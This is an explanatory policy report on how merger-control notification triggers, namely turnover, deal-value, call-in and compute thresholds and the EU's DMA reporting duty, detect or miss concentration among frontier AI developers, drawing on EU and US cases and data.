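# Notification triggers for detecting concentration in frontier AI: turnover, deal value, compute and call-in powers compared

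## What a notification trigger does and how AI capability becomes concentrated

A notification trigger is the legal test that determines when a company must tell a government about a deal or an AI model. Most triggers belong to merger control, the part of competition law that lets an authority review one company's purchase of another and try to stop it if it would harm competition. The usual test is a turnover threshold, which requires companies to file when their annual sales exceed set amounts. Germany and Austria also use a transaction-value threshold, based on the price paid. Italy's competition authority has a call-in power, which lets it demand or open a review of a deal that met no automatic test. Recent AI laws add a compute threshold, which applies to a model rather than a deal and is based on the number of calculations used to train it.

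These tests matter for advanced AI because a handful of frontier developers train the most capable models, and that group can become smaller or more powerful with little public evidence. To find out, a government has to rely on mandatory reports, its own power to ask questions, or the press. Each kind of trigger covers some of these changes and misses others, and each takes up companies' and officials' time.

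### Filing, waiting and clearance

In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act sets the notification procedure. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains that the Act is meant to give it and the Justice Department, the two federal competition agencies, information about large deals before they happen. The duty to notify generally applies only if the deal meets a minimum value and the companies meet a minimum size. The FTC updates these thresholds every year, and some purchases of shares, assets and land are exempt. For most deals that meet the thresholds, the buyer and seller both file forms with data about their industry and their own businesses. A fee is due, and the parties must wait before completing the deal.

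The waiting period lasts 30 days, or 15 for a cash tender offer (a bid made directly to shareholders) or a bankruptcy. During that time, staff at the two agencies decide which agency will review the deal. That agency can end the waiting period early, let it run out, or send each company a "second request", a demand for internal documents and data about its products and markets. After a second request, the companies cannot close the deal until both have substantially complied, and the agency then typically has another 30 days. After that, it can drop the matter, negotiate a settlement that restores competition, or ask a federal court for an injunction. Unless a court blocks the deal, the companies may then close it.

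Learning about a deal, reviewing it and blocking it are therefore separate steps. From the filing, the government learns that a deal exists, who the parties are and roughly what they do. Staff with limited time then choose a small number of filings for in-depth review. In the United States, blocking a deal requires a judge's order, although some companies give up once they learn that a challenge is likely. A notification trigger governs only the first step. Even a strict trigger gains a government little if nobody has time to read the filings, and a government that has other ways to find out about deals may lose little by having a weak one.

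Notification rules differ in other countries. Culliford and Anderson (2020), in *Current issues in international merger control*, counted more than 130 countries with merger regimes, most of them mandatory and "suspensory", meaning that companies may not complete a deal before clearance. The International Competition Network (ICN), an association of competition authorities, recognises other arrangements in its *Recommended Practices for Merger Notification and Review Procedures*. In some countries companies must file but may complete the deal during the review, and in others filing is voluntary. An authority may also keep "residual jurisdiction", a power to review deals below the mandatory thresholds, in which case the ICN suggests a time limit to spare companies years of uncertainty.

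The waiting rule matters because an authority can keep two companies apart before a deal closes more easily than it can separate them a year later, when the buyer has already absorbed the other company's staff, code and customers. In an AI start-up, the staff and code are most of what the buyer acquires.

The ICN advises basing mandatory thresholds on objective quantities such as assets or sales. It advises against using market share, because companies and officials can argue about it for months before anyone knows whether a filing is due. It also recommends requiring a local nexus, a link to the country such as sales or assets there, because notifying harmless deals uses up companies' and officials' time without improving enforcement. These thresholds work well for a cement company but less well for a young AI company with famous researchers and hardly any revenue, which explains much of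 what goes wrong with AI deals. The ICN noted that several countries were looking at high-priced deals for targets with few local sales, but called it "premature" to change its advice.

### Five routes to concentration

Frontier capability can gather in fewer hands by at least five routes, and lawmakers wrote merger rules with mainly one of them in mind.

The simplest case is one company buying another. In September 2026 the chip maker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish and download openly available AI models, for $12.93 billion. The concern is about the link between two layers of the industry, since Hugging Face doesn't compete with Nvidia in making chips. The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters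 reports*. Merger law plainly applies to the deal, but a filing duty may not. The EU's rules normally require at least two of the companies to have EU sales above €250 million each, and Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*, gives Hugging Face's annual revenue as only $150 million.

A buyer can also hire a start-up's key staff and license its technology, leaving the company formally independent. Nvidia did roughly this with Groq, a designer of AI chips. Bao Yilong (2026), summarising Reuters' reporting for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, writes that the Justice Department has examined the Groq licence and the recruitment of Groq's engineers alongside Nvidia's ordinary acquisitions. A hire-and-licence deal often involves a large payment but does not transfer the company, and the legal definition of a merger may depend on such a transfer.

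The third route is a minority stake tied to cloud supply. A cloud company invests in an AI developer, and the developer commits to spend much of the money on the investor's cloud services. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes this pattern in Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and in Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies obtained equity and a share of revenue, as well as varying degrees of consultation rights, exclusivity and access to sensitive technical and business information.

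The sums have since grown. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports from the prospectus that Amazon held 14.6% and Google 13.4% when Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, all in non-voting stock. Anthropic has also committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and about $121.3 billion with Google over the coming years, whether or not it uses the capacity. A legal test based on voting rights would find almost nothing here. The ICN's own examples of an objective share test are 25% or 50% of voting or equity rights, and both holdings are well below these levels. The two companies' influence comes instead from Anthropic's dependence on cloud providers for computing and sales. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the cloud companies may put their own computing needs first, and about 44% of its revenue in the first nine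 months of 2026 came through their marketplaces.

Companies can also pool compute, the computing capacity needed to train and run models, by building data centres together or renting capacity to one another. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, notes that SpaceX, whose AI arm is itself a frontier developer, now rents out some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX, Google and other suppliers came to $517 billion in less than a year, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. These are supply contracts, so no company changes owner. The ICN advises against applying merger rules to cooperation that the parties can easily reverse. But a ten-year commitment that falls due "regardless of actual usage" is hard to reverse, so that advice does not settle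 whether such contracts belong in merger control.

Internal growth involves no deals between companies beyond ordinary purchases of chips and electricity. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, from the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips to about 1.7 million. Merger filings could not record this growth, but a compute threshold might, because the duty to notify would depend on the model rather than on a deal.

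How concentrated AI appears depends on whether one counts the owners or the users of compute. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. However, OpenAI and Anthropic train frontier models while owning very little of the hardware they use, and Epoch AI has argued that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. The 71% figure is therefore better evidence of who can ration capacity than of who leads in capability.

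### Why governments want to see it

One reason is market power, a company's ability to raise prices or shut out competitors without losing its customers. Bologa lists the pressures in AI: the enormous capital that data centres and chips require, high switching costs, a few platforms that dominate distribution, and the temptation to make customers take one product to get another. Bologa cites the economists Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton, who describe a double harm in which market power lowers the wages of displaced workers and raises the price of the AI that displaced them. Opponents of early intervention fear that scrutiny will slow innovation and adoption. Supporters answer that governments took a hands-off approach to the internet and then found key markets monopolised.

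The other reason concerns political and security power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) raises the possibility that concentrated access could give a few organisations disproportionate economic or political authority. It adds that wide diffusion is also dangerous, and that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) argues that the difficulty for states is that private firms decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. Officials need to know about these decisions before they can respond to them.

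In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI development if they one day conclude that they must. Barnett recommends acting early because the point of no return may pass unnoticed. Much of the danger Barnett describes comes from the spread of hardware and dangerous models, which is closer to the opposite of concentration. A government worried about that spread might even prefer a few large developers it can watch to hundreds it cannot, but it would need early information either way.

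How long concentration lasts may depend on the capability. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) distinguishes tasks where better performance is always worth more from tasks where performance has a ceiling. In tasks without a ceiling, developers that can keep paying for exponentially more compute can entrench their lead and perhaps dictate the terms of use. Smaller developers eventually catch up in tasks that have one. A merger of two leading developers could therefore have a lasting effect on concentration in open-ended scientific research, for example, but only a temporary effect in a routine task that cheap models will soon do equally well.

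Counting the deals a trigger missed requires first deciding which deals were relevant. A competition official might include a chip maker's purchase of a software platform and leave out a defence ministry's exclusive contract with a developer, while a security official might do the reverse.

### Miss rate, yield and filing burden

Once there is a definition of relevance, the miss rate is a simple fraction:

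miss rate = relevant deals not notified ÷ all relevant deals

In a hypothetical country, 40 relevant AI deals happen in a year. The authority receives 200 merger filings from all industries, 10 of which concern relevant AI deals. The other 30 relevant deals met no trigger, so the miss rate is 30 ÷ 40, or 75%. The relevant share of filings is 10 ÷ 200, or 5%. The country could cut its miss rate to zero by making every deal notifiable, but the relevant share of its filings would then fall towards zero.

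Yield is the share of notified deals that lead to an in-depth review or an intervention. If the authority opens in-depth reviews of six of its 200 filings, the yield is 3%, whatever industries the six come from. A low yield is hard to interpret. It could mean that the trigger catches harmless deals, that the authority lacks the staff to pursue harmful ones, or that companies dropped their most harmful deals because they knew they would have to file.

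Filing burden covers the hours, fees, legal costs and delay that the duty imposes on companies, plus the authority's own time. If each filing takes 100 hours in total, the 200 filings take 20,000 hours, or 2,000 for each relevant deal detected. If the country then lowers its threshold, so that the authority receives 1,000 filings and detects 30 of the 40 relevant deals, the miss rate falls to 25% but the burden rises to 100,000 hours. Each of the 20 additional relevant deals takes 4,000 hours to detect, twice as many as the earlier ones. Whether the extra hours are worthwhile depends on how much harm the additional deals could do, which these numbers don't measure.

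An authority can calculate its yield from its own records and estimate the burden by asking companies. The miss rate is much harder to estimate because its denominator includes deals nobody reported. In the invented country, officials know about the ten deals reported to them. If they read about eight more in the press, they will calculate a miss rate of 8 ÷ 18, or 44%, when the true rate is 75%. Discovering another missed deal always raises the figure, so an estimate from an incomplete list is a minimum, as long as officials recognise the relevant deals among their filings.

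Authorities and researchers can fill in the list in a few ways, the most direct of which is a compulsory information order. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency require written answers to specific questions from companies it has not accused of anything, and the FTC sent such orders to five companies in January 2024 for its study of AI partnerships. Its staff said that press releases and public reports had "left gaps" in their understanding. But the agency had picked the three partnerships it studied because public reporting showed them to be the largest, so it learned the terms of deals that were already public and could not learn how many others there were. To find unknown deals, an agency has to ask companies to list every acquisition they never reported, as the FTC did in its study of five large technology platforms.

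Researchers can also learn what a threshold misses when a country raises it, by studying the deals that would have required a filing the year before but no longer do. A 2016 OECD paper proposes a more deliberate version, in which the authority keeps jurisdiction for a transition period over deals that the old threshold would have caught, to test what the higher one would miss. This method covers only deals that fall between the two thresholds, so it misses start-ups too small for either and hire-and-licence deals that the law never counted as mergers.

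Commercial deal databases have broader coverage and cost less. They draw on announcements, company accounts and news reports, and researchers can compare them with an authority's filings. They are weakest on small private purchases, where the parties often keep the price secret, and on arrangements not recorded as acquisitions. That is a problem for AI, where hiring a team or signing a long cloud contract may matter more than most of the purchases listed.

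Internal growth involves no deals to list, so the denominator has to be models or developers, and the developers hold the relevant information. OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has directly disclosed its computing capacity over time in terms of electrical power. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had between about 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so it could have been well behind OpenAI or well ahead.

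## EU turnover thresholds and the attempts to reach deals below them

The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2004), known as the EU Merger Regulation, sets the sales thresholds above which companies must notify a deal to the European Commission, the EU's executive and main competition authority. Sales thresholds worked poorly for young internet companies and now work poorly for AI start-ups, so the Commission has tried several ways to learn of deals below them. In 2021 it began inviting national authorities to refer such deals to it, but the EU's highest court stopped the practice in 2024. Since 2023 a separate law has required a few very large technology companies to report their digital acquisitions, however small.

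### The two turnover tests

The Regulation applies only to "concentrations", which are mergers between independent companies, acquisitions of control, and joint ventures that operate as lasting businesses of their own. A stake that brings no control is outside the rules. In 2014 the Commission considered including such stakes, but it later dropped the idea, according to its staff study *Evaluation of procedural and jurisdictional aspects of EU merger control* (2021). It saw too little evidence of a need and expected the change to be complicated. The non-voting shares that Amazon and Google hold in Anthropic would therefore need no filing, whatever the companies' sales, unless some other right gave Amazon or Google control.

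If a deal is a concentration, the next step is to add up turnover. In a takeover, this includes the turnover of the buyer's whole corporate group and the target, but not the seller's other businesses. A deal qualifies if it meets every condition in either column below.

| Condition | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide turnover of all the companies combined | over €5 billion | over €2.5 billion |
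| EU turnover of each of at least two companies | over €250 million | over €100 million |
| Combined turnover in each of at least three member states | none | over €100 million |
| Turnover of each of at least two companies in each of those three states | none | over €25 million |

The one exception is that if each company makes more than two-thirds of its EU turnover in the same member state, that country's authority has jurisdiction. Otherwise the Commission has exclusive jurisdiction, and the companies must notify it and wait for clearance. This also benefits the companies, because one EU review replaces a series of national ones.

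For a start-up, the condition that matters is usually that two companies must each have enough EU turnover. Suppose a buyer with €60 billion of worldwide turnover, €12 billion of it in the EU, pays €20 billion for a target with €400 million of worldwide turnover, €90 million of it in the EU. Their combined turnover is far above both worldwide thresholds, but the deal fails both tests because only the buyer has more than €100 million of EU turnover. The buyer's EU turnover cannot make up for the target's shortfall, and neither test considers the price.

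Companies find these tests easy to apply because large firms already have audited accounts. Between 2014 and 2020 they consulted the Commission 484 times on whether it had jurisdiction, much more often about matters such as a change of control than about turnover. Since the first merger regulation took effect in 1990, the Commission has found only one buyer in breach for failing to notify because it had miscalculated its turnover.

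### A $19 billion deal below the thresholds

In February 2014 Facebook agreed to buy WhatsApp for $19 billion. WhatsApp had 600 million users, between 50 and 150 million of them in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). But its worldwide revenue in 2013 was only about $10 million, and it would have needed at least €100 million in the EU alone to meet the easier of the two turnover tests.

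The Commission reviewed Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp only because Facebook asked it to. Article 4(5) of the EU Merger Regulation lets companies request a single EU review if at least three member states could otherwise review their deal. Exactly three could review this one, namely Cyprus, Spain and the United Kingdom. The Commission cleared it without conditions after a first-phase investigation.

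Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp, the largest messaging deal of its time, reached the Commission because it fell under three national merger laws and Facebook preferred one review to three. The UK was one of those three countries and has since left the EU, so the same three would no longer be enough. Germany and Austria added transaction-value thresholds in 2017, and one of them would probably be the third country today. A company whose deal falls under only one or two national laws still cannot use Article 4(5) to request a Commission review.

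### The 2021 staff evaluation

European Commission staff trace the debate about the thresholds to the WhatsApp case. They began their evaluation in August 2016 and published it in March 2021. They first asked for opinions, and 61 of 98 respondents saw no gap, or no significant one. Companies and their lawyers have an interest in fewer filings. National competition authorities have less reason to want that, but only three of the 15 that answered saw a gap.

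The staff then looked for missed deals themselves, using the more than 3,500 deals worth over €1 billion in Bloomberg's financial database from 2015 to 2019. The Commission had reviewed an estimated 10% to 13% of them in each year, and 18% to 29% of those above €5 billion. These rates make the gap look larger than it was, because many of the deals had no connection with Europe, and the list also included planned deals that were never completed and investments that did not amount to concentrations.

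So the staff examined 744 of the deals individually. They chose those in which the price was more than five times the target's annual sales, and added all the high-value deals in pharmaceuticals, biotechnology, advertising, the internet, software and media. Of these, 191 appeared to be concentrations with some link to the EEA and effects in more than one country. In 87 of the 191, the companies' businesses overlapped or were connected closely enough that the Commission might have wanted to review the deal. Forty-two were in the digital sector, 24 in pharmaceuticals and biotechnology, and 21 in other sectors.

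The count of 87 greatly overstates the number of harmful deals. The staff worked from public information and counted any overlap that was not insignificant. About half of the 191 deals were reviewed, or could have been, by at least one national authority. None of these required remedies (conditions such as selling part of the business) under any EU country's merger rules, and only one seems to have raised competition concerns in any other jurisdiction.

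However, 87 is probably too low a count of the deals worth examining, because the €1 billion cut-off excluded most purchases by large technology companies. Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft made only six purchases above that amount from 2015 to 2019, while a British expert panel counted about 250 purchases of all sizes by the same companies over five years. The staff listed smaller deals that might have deserved an EU review, including Amazon's purchase of the doorbell-camera maker Ring and Facebook's of the image library Giphy.

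Respondents to the consultation mentioned a deal even more relevant to AI, Google's $600 million purchase of DeepMind in 2014. DeepMind was then a small British research company and is now the centre of Google's work on frontier models. The EU did not review the deal, which would also have fallen below a €1 billion value threshold.

These figures do not show what share of relevant deals the thresholds missed, because the staff did not apply the same loose standard to the deals that companies notified. The staff concluded that the number of relevant deals outside the thresholds was very difficult to quantify.

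### Why the staff did not recommend a value threshold

The obvious fix was to make companies notify any deal above a certain price. The staff estimated that a €1 billion threshold, limited to deals with a sufficient link to the EEA, would have added about 300 filings a year, an increase of about 75%. A €5 billion threshold would have added just over 50, an increase of 10% to 15%.

The 87 deals of possible interest come to about 17 a year. If the 300 extra filings had included no others, the Commission would have received about 17 filings for each deal it might have wanted to review, and most of those deals would have turned out to be harmless. The real ratio may have been lower, since the staff had looked closely only at the kinds of deal most likely to matter.

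Price was also a mediocre guide to a deal's importance. Property deals were the largest group among those with a high price relative to sales, and digital and pharmaceutical deals together made up only 15% to 25% of deals above €1 billion. Requiring a high ratio of price to sales would have helped a little. Of the 27 deals with a link to the EEA and a price above ten times sales, 60% were of possible interest, compared with 46% of all 191 deals. But a filter at that level would have missed most of the deals the Commission was looking for.

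Respondents also raised practical objections. The price of a company may depend on later payments tied to its results, or on a share price that moves between signing and closing. The price also doesn't show where the company does business, so the law needs a separate test of local nexus. If that test required local sales or assets, as in the United States, it would probably not have covered the acquisition of WhatsApp, which had hardly any sales in the EEA and no assets there.

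The staff concluded that a value threshold would raise costs for companies and the Commission without catching all the deals that the turnover thresholds miss. They added that the German and Austrian authorities had so far unconditionally cleared every deal notified under the new national value thresholds. This covered only about three years, and the staff thought it might be too early to draw conclusions.

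However, the staff also cited several reviews in which the Commission had found that a merger threatened competition in a market where one of the companies had little or no turnover, often because it was still developing its product. Examples included *Bayer/Monsanto* and *Dow/DuPont*, two mergers of agricultural chemical companies. The Commission could examine these mergers only because the companies had sales in other markets. The acquisition of a start-up doing the same research with nothing else to sell would have escaped review, and many young AI laboratories fit that description. The staff's answer was to make more use of a power already in the Regulation.

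### Article 22 and the policy of 2021

Under Article 22, a member state may ask the Commission to review a concentration that falls below the EU thresholds. The deal must affect trade between member states and threaten to affect competition significantly in the state that asks. That state must make the request within 15 working days of the notification or, if none is required, of the date the deal was "made known" to it. Other member states may join the request. If the Commission accepts, it reviews the deal only for the territory of the states that asked or joined.

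Lawmakers wrote Article 22 in 1989 largely for countries without their own merger laws, such as the Netherlands, which is why lawyers still call it the "Dutch clause". By 2021 every member state except Luxembourg had a merger law. The Commission had meanwhile come to discourage countries from referring deals they could not review themselves, because it thought such deals were generally too small to matter across the EU. It received only 34 requests under Article 22 between 2004 and 2020, compared with 384 from companies under Article 4(5).

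Referred deals tended to raise more serious competition concerns than most notified deals. European Commission staff listed 31 significant digital and pharmaceutical deals that had arrived through either referral route, including Microsoft's purchase of the code-hosting platform GitHub and Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, which makes networking equipment for data centres. Nine of the 31 (29%) led to an in-depth investigation or an intervention, compared with about 8% of all notifications. Part of the difference is because staff had picked these deals for their significance.

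On 26 March 2021, the day it published the evaluation, the Commission also announced that it would accept some referrals from countries that had no power to review the deal themselves. A law-firm summary on JD Supra called this change the key result of the exercise. The Commission's guidance pointed to companies whose turnover understated their importance, such as start-ups with great competitive potential and important innovators. The change created no new filing duty, but it gave the Commission something close to a call-in power over deals of any size, provided that at least one country requested a referral.

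The first target was Illumina, an American maker of DNA-sequencing machines. In September 2020 it had agreed to pay about $8 billion for Grail, a company developing blood tests to detect cancer early. Grail had no sales in the EU, so Illumina did not have to notify any authority there. After receiving a complaint, the Commission invited member states in February 2021 to refer the deal. France did so in March, Belgium, Greece, the Netherlands, Iceland and Norway joined the request, and the Commission accepted the case in April.

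Illumina went to court and, in August 2021, completed the purchase without waiting for clearance. The Commission was concerned that Grail's competitors needed Illumina's machines to develop their own tests, and that Illumina would have reason to hold those competitors back. It prohibited the deal in September 2022, fined Illumina €432 million in 2023 for closing early, and ordered it to give Grail up.

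### The dispute over legal certainty

*Illumina v Commission* concerned who decides which deals are subject to review, and when a company is entitled to know. The Commission argued that Article 22 covers "any concentration" that meets its conditions and does not mention national thresholds. It also argued from the article's purpose that lower thresholds would impose filings on hundreds of harmless deals to catch a few harmful ones, whereas referrals would let it pick out those few. It added that companies could consult published criteria and, if in doubt, ask the authorities for an early view. The General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, accepted the Commission's reading in July 2022.

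Illumina and Grail replied that thresholds are useful because a company can check them before it signs a deal. Under the new policy, a deal below every threshold in every country could still be reviewed, and possibly blocked, because one national authority had referred it to the Commission. The time limit on referrals gave little protection, since a deal nobody had to notify might be "made known" to an authority long after signing. The Commission's guidance also allowed referrals after closing, generally for up to six months. To be sure of its position, a buyer would have had to describe its deal to authorities across Europe, which would have brought back much of the filing burden the policy was meant to avoid.

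The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, sided with the companies on 3 September 2024. It held that the Commission may not encourage or accept referrals from a national authority that has no power to review the deal under national law. The judges found the wording inconclusive and looked at the history and aims of the Regulation. They concluded that Article 22 was meant for countries without merger control and to spare companies several parallel reviews, not to correct thresholds that proved too high. Companies also needed to be able to work out in advance whether they had to notify, which the Commission's reading prevented. If the thresholds were inadequate, the EU's legislators could change them, and member states could lower their own.

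The Commission then withdrew its decisions against Illumina, including the fine. Illumina had already spun Grail off in June 2024, after the FTC also ordered it to do so.

The policy had been very selective in picking out harmful deals. The Commission accepted only three referrals under it in about three and a half years. It prohibited the first deal, and the companies abandoned the other two. In one of those, Qualcomm, a chip designer, had planned to buy Autotalks, an Israeli maker of chips that let vehicles communicate. Qualcomm bought Autotalks in 2025, after the referral route had closed. Three cases are too few to show how many harmful deals the policy missed, and nobody has counted the companies that changed their plans or paid for legal advice because of it. The judgment soon affected AI too, as seven member states withdrew their requests for a review of Microsoft's hire-and-licence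 deal with the AI start-up Inflection.

### What remains of Article 22

In July 2025, the General Court clarified in *Brasserie Nationale v Commission* that a country with no merger control may still use Article 22, which was written for that situation. Brasserie Nationale, a Luxembourg brewer, wanted to buy Boissons Heintz, a drinks wholesaler in the same country. Luxembourg had no merger law, and its competition authority referred the deal to the Commission, which accepted it. The brewer challenged that decision and lost.

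Taken with *Illumina*, this means that Luxembourg could refer a deal because it had no merger law, while France could not refer Grail because the deal did not meet the thresholds in French merger law. This odd result follows from the article's history, but it does little to help supervise AI deals, which will rarely threaten competition in Luxembourg in particular.

A country with its own call-in power can still refer deals below its thresholds to the Commission, because it has jurisdiction to review them. The 2021 evaluation listed Ireland, Sweden, Latvia and Slovenia as having such powers. Italy has since added one and used it to refer Nvidia's purchase of the Israeli software start-up Run:ai. Companies therefore still face the uncertainty that troubled the Court, but it now comes from national laws, and they have to know which countries have call-in powers.

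In *Towercast* (March 2023), the Court of Justice held that a national authority may also examine a merger that fell below all the thresholds after it has been completed, as a possible abuse of the buyer's existing dominant position. The authority has to find out about the deal itself and prove dominance first, and it may have to separate companies that have already combined.

### Reports from the largest platforms

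The duty to report a deal under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) depends on who the buyer is. The Commission designates as "gatekeepers" large digital companies with one or more services that businesses depend on to reach customers. Under Article 14, a gatekeeper must inform the Commission of any intended concentration if the merging companies or the target provide digital services or enable the collection of data, whatever the target's sales or the price. The gatekeeper must give the companies' turnover and activities, the deal's value, the reasons for it and the member states concerned.

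The gatekeeper must send this information before it completes the deal, but it need not wait for an answer. Article 14 is meant to keep the list of gatekeepers and their services up to date, follow trends in the digital sector, and help member states decide whether to refer a deal under Article 22. A post on a Wolters Kluwer competition law blog notes that, according to the DMA's preamble, the article is not primarily aimed at "killer acquisitions", in which a buyer takes over a rival to shut down its product.

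The reporting duty in Article 14 of the Digital Markets Act has lost much of its force. Bruegel, a Brussels economics think tank, describes it as designed to work with Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation, so that reports under Article 14 would reveal deals that could be brought in for review under Article 22. The Commission still passes every report to the member states, but since *Illumina* a country can refer a reported deal only if its own merger law covers it.

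The European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) records 3 reports in 2023, 16 in 2024 and 36 in 2025. The 2023 figure covers only a few months because the first designations came that September. AI was the focus of the "vast majority" of the acquisitions reported in 2025, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), written for the first review of the DMA.

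Several of the reports concerned hiring deals. The annual report's examples are Google's deals with Upollo, Logic and Rhythm, and the electronics company HTC, and Amazon's deal with Pixwise. The Commission decides case by case whether such an agreement is a concentration. Some gatekeepers reported these deals as a precaution, although they did not think the law required it. Reporting carried little risk for them, because an Article 14 report does not start a merger review or delay closing. They would have much more reason to resist a merger filing for the same deal.

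It is hard to tell how complete the reports are. The British panel's figure of 250 acquisitions by five companies in five years is about 50 a year, so 36 reports from seven companies in 2025 looks low. The companies may be buying less than they used to, or they may be leaving out deals they do not regard as concentrations. Minority stakes and cloud contracts fall outside the duty because they do not count as concentrations. The Commission publishes its summaries at least four months after it receives a report, to protect business secrets, so the public learns of the deals late.

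### The frontier developers outside the duty

At the end of 2025 the gatekeepers were Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. Article 14 therefore covers several companies that train frontier models, including Google, but not OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX's AI arm or the French developer Mistral. Google must report even the hiring of a few engineers if it amounts to a concentration. OpenAI did not have to send the Commission an Article 14 report when it bought io, a start-up designing AI devices, for about $6.5 billion in 2025. Nvidia is not a gatekeeper either, so Article 14 does not require it to report a purchase of Hugging Face.

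OpenAI and Anthropic are large enough to meet the size test for gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act. A company meets it if its EU turnover was at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or if its average market value was at least €75 billion in the last one, and both companies are worth several times that. But a gatekeeper must also provide a "core platform service", such as a search engine, an app store or a social network, and the Act's list of these services has no category for AI models or chatbots. The service must also have had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU in each of the last three financial years. Some respondents to the Commission's consultation thought three years was too long for services that change as quickly as AI.

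A company that meets the numerical thresholds can still argue that its service is not an important gateway. The Commission accepted this argument in 2024 for the social network X, which now belongs to the same group as SpaceX's AI arm. The Commission can also designate a service that falls short of the thresholds after a market investigation. In November 2025 it opened two such investigations, into the cloud services of Amazon and Microsoft, and aimed to finish them within 12 months. Neither investigation can extend the Article 14 duty to another company, because Amazon and Microsoft are already gatekeepers.

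### Reform in 2026

Neither of the main reforms in 2026 altered the turnover tests. The Commission has adopted new merger guidelines for deals notified from 1 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026). They contain its first guidance on killer acquisitions, but they cover how the Commission assesses a deal, while the Regulation determines which deals reach it. The Commission may now be better prepared to assess a purchase like that of DeepMind, but the companies may still not have to notify it.

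The European Commission decided in April 2026, in its review of the DMA, that the designation system worked well and that the form for Article 14 reports needed no changes. It is considering whether some AI services count as "virtual assistants", a category on the law's list, and whether to investigate adding AI services as a new category. Gatekeepers and their allies urged caution, arguing that competition in AI is strong and the services are still new.

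Either change could matter for merger control as well as for the conduct rules, the review's main subject. The duty to report applies to the whole company, so if the Commission designated OpenAI for a single service, it would have to report all its digital acquisitions.

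## What happened when the United States raised its filing threshold

The European Commission's staff could not establish what share of relevant deals the EU thresholds missed. The United States offers better evidence because it raised its main filing threshold from $15 million to $50 million in February 2001, and economists have studied the effects. Most of their data predate the AI boom, but they show fairly directly what a government loses when companies stop reporting smaller deals.

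### The tests in 2026

Unlike the EU tests, which depend on sales, the American test starts with the price. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act, a deal may need a filing if it leaves the buyer holding more than $133.9 million of the target's voting shares or assets. Greenberg Traurig's *2026 HSR Merger Notification Thresholds & Fees Announced* (2026) gives this figure for deals closing since 17 February 2026. The threshold is adjusted each year for growth in the US economy, and the next adjustment is due in early 2027. Shares the buyer already owns count towards the total, so buying in instalments does not avoid the test.

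Any deal above $535.5 million needs a filing, however small the companies are, unless an exemption applies. Below that amount there is also a "size-of-person" test. One side must have annual sales or total assets of at least $267.8 million, and the other at least $26.8 million. For a target that is not a manufacturer, such as a software company, only assets count until its sales reach $267.8 million, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026*, a guide for lawyers.

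If a large technology company pays $500 million for a software firm with $100 million of annual sales and $20 million of assets on its balance sheet, the companies do not have to file. The firm's code and its engineers' skill may be worth far more than $20 million, but accounting rules generally keep them off the balance sheet. Cash does count, so an AI start-up that had just raised $100 million from investors would meet the test.

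At higher deal prices, US filing rules do not consider the target's size, so Hugging Face's modest revenue does not exempt Nvidia from filing there, though it may in the EU.

Several exemptions matter for AI. An American company buying shares in a foreign one need not file unless the target has more than $133.9 million in US assets or annual US sales. Google's purchase of DeepMind would probably be exempt on this basis, whatever the price. Purely passive investors may also buy up to 10% of a company's voting shares without filing. Otherwise the Act, unlike the EU rules, covers even small minority stakes if they are worth enough. But it applies to voting shares, so Amazon's and Google's non-voting stock in Anthropic falls outside it unless they convert it into voting shares. Hire-and-licence deals usually fall outside it too.

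The filing fee depends on the price of the deal.

| Value of the deal | Filing fee in 2026 |
|---|---|
| under $189.6 million | $35,000 |
| $189.6 million to $586.9 million | $110,000 |
| $586.9 million to $1.174 billion | $275,000 |
| $1.174 billion to $2.347 billion | $440,000 |
| $2.347 billion to $5.869 billion | $875,000 |
| $5.869 billion or more | $2,460,000 |

A company that fails to file, or that closes a deal too early, faces a penalty of up to $54,540 a day. The FTC has usually excused a first accidental failure if the company reports it and makes the missing filing.

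### Filings and investigations before and after 2001

In *Stealth Consolidation* (2019), the economist Thomas Wollmann used the 2001 change as a natural experiment, dividing mergers between 1994 and 2011 into two groups by size. "Never-exempt" deals were large enough to need a filing throughout, while "newly exempt" deals needed one only before the change. The yearly averages below come from Wollmann's *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"* (2018), which leaves out 2001.

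| Average per year | 1994–2000 | 2002–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Filings, newly exempt deals | 1,732 | 5 |
| Filings, never-exempt deals | 1,240 | 950 |
| Investigations, newly exempt deals | 160 | 12 |
| Investigations, never-exempt deals | 286 | 250 |
| Mergers, newly exempt | 2,128 | 1,595 |
| Mergers, never exempt | 1,536 | 1,271 |

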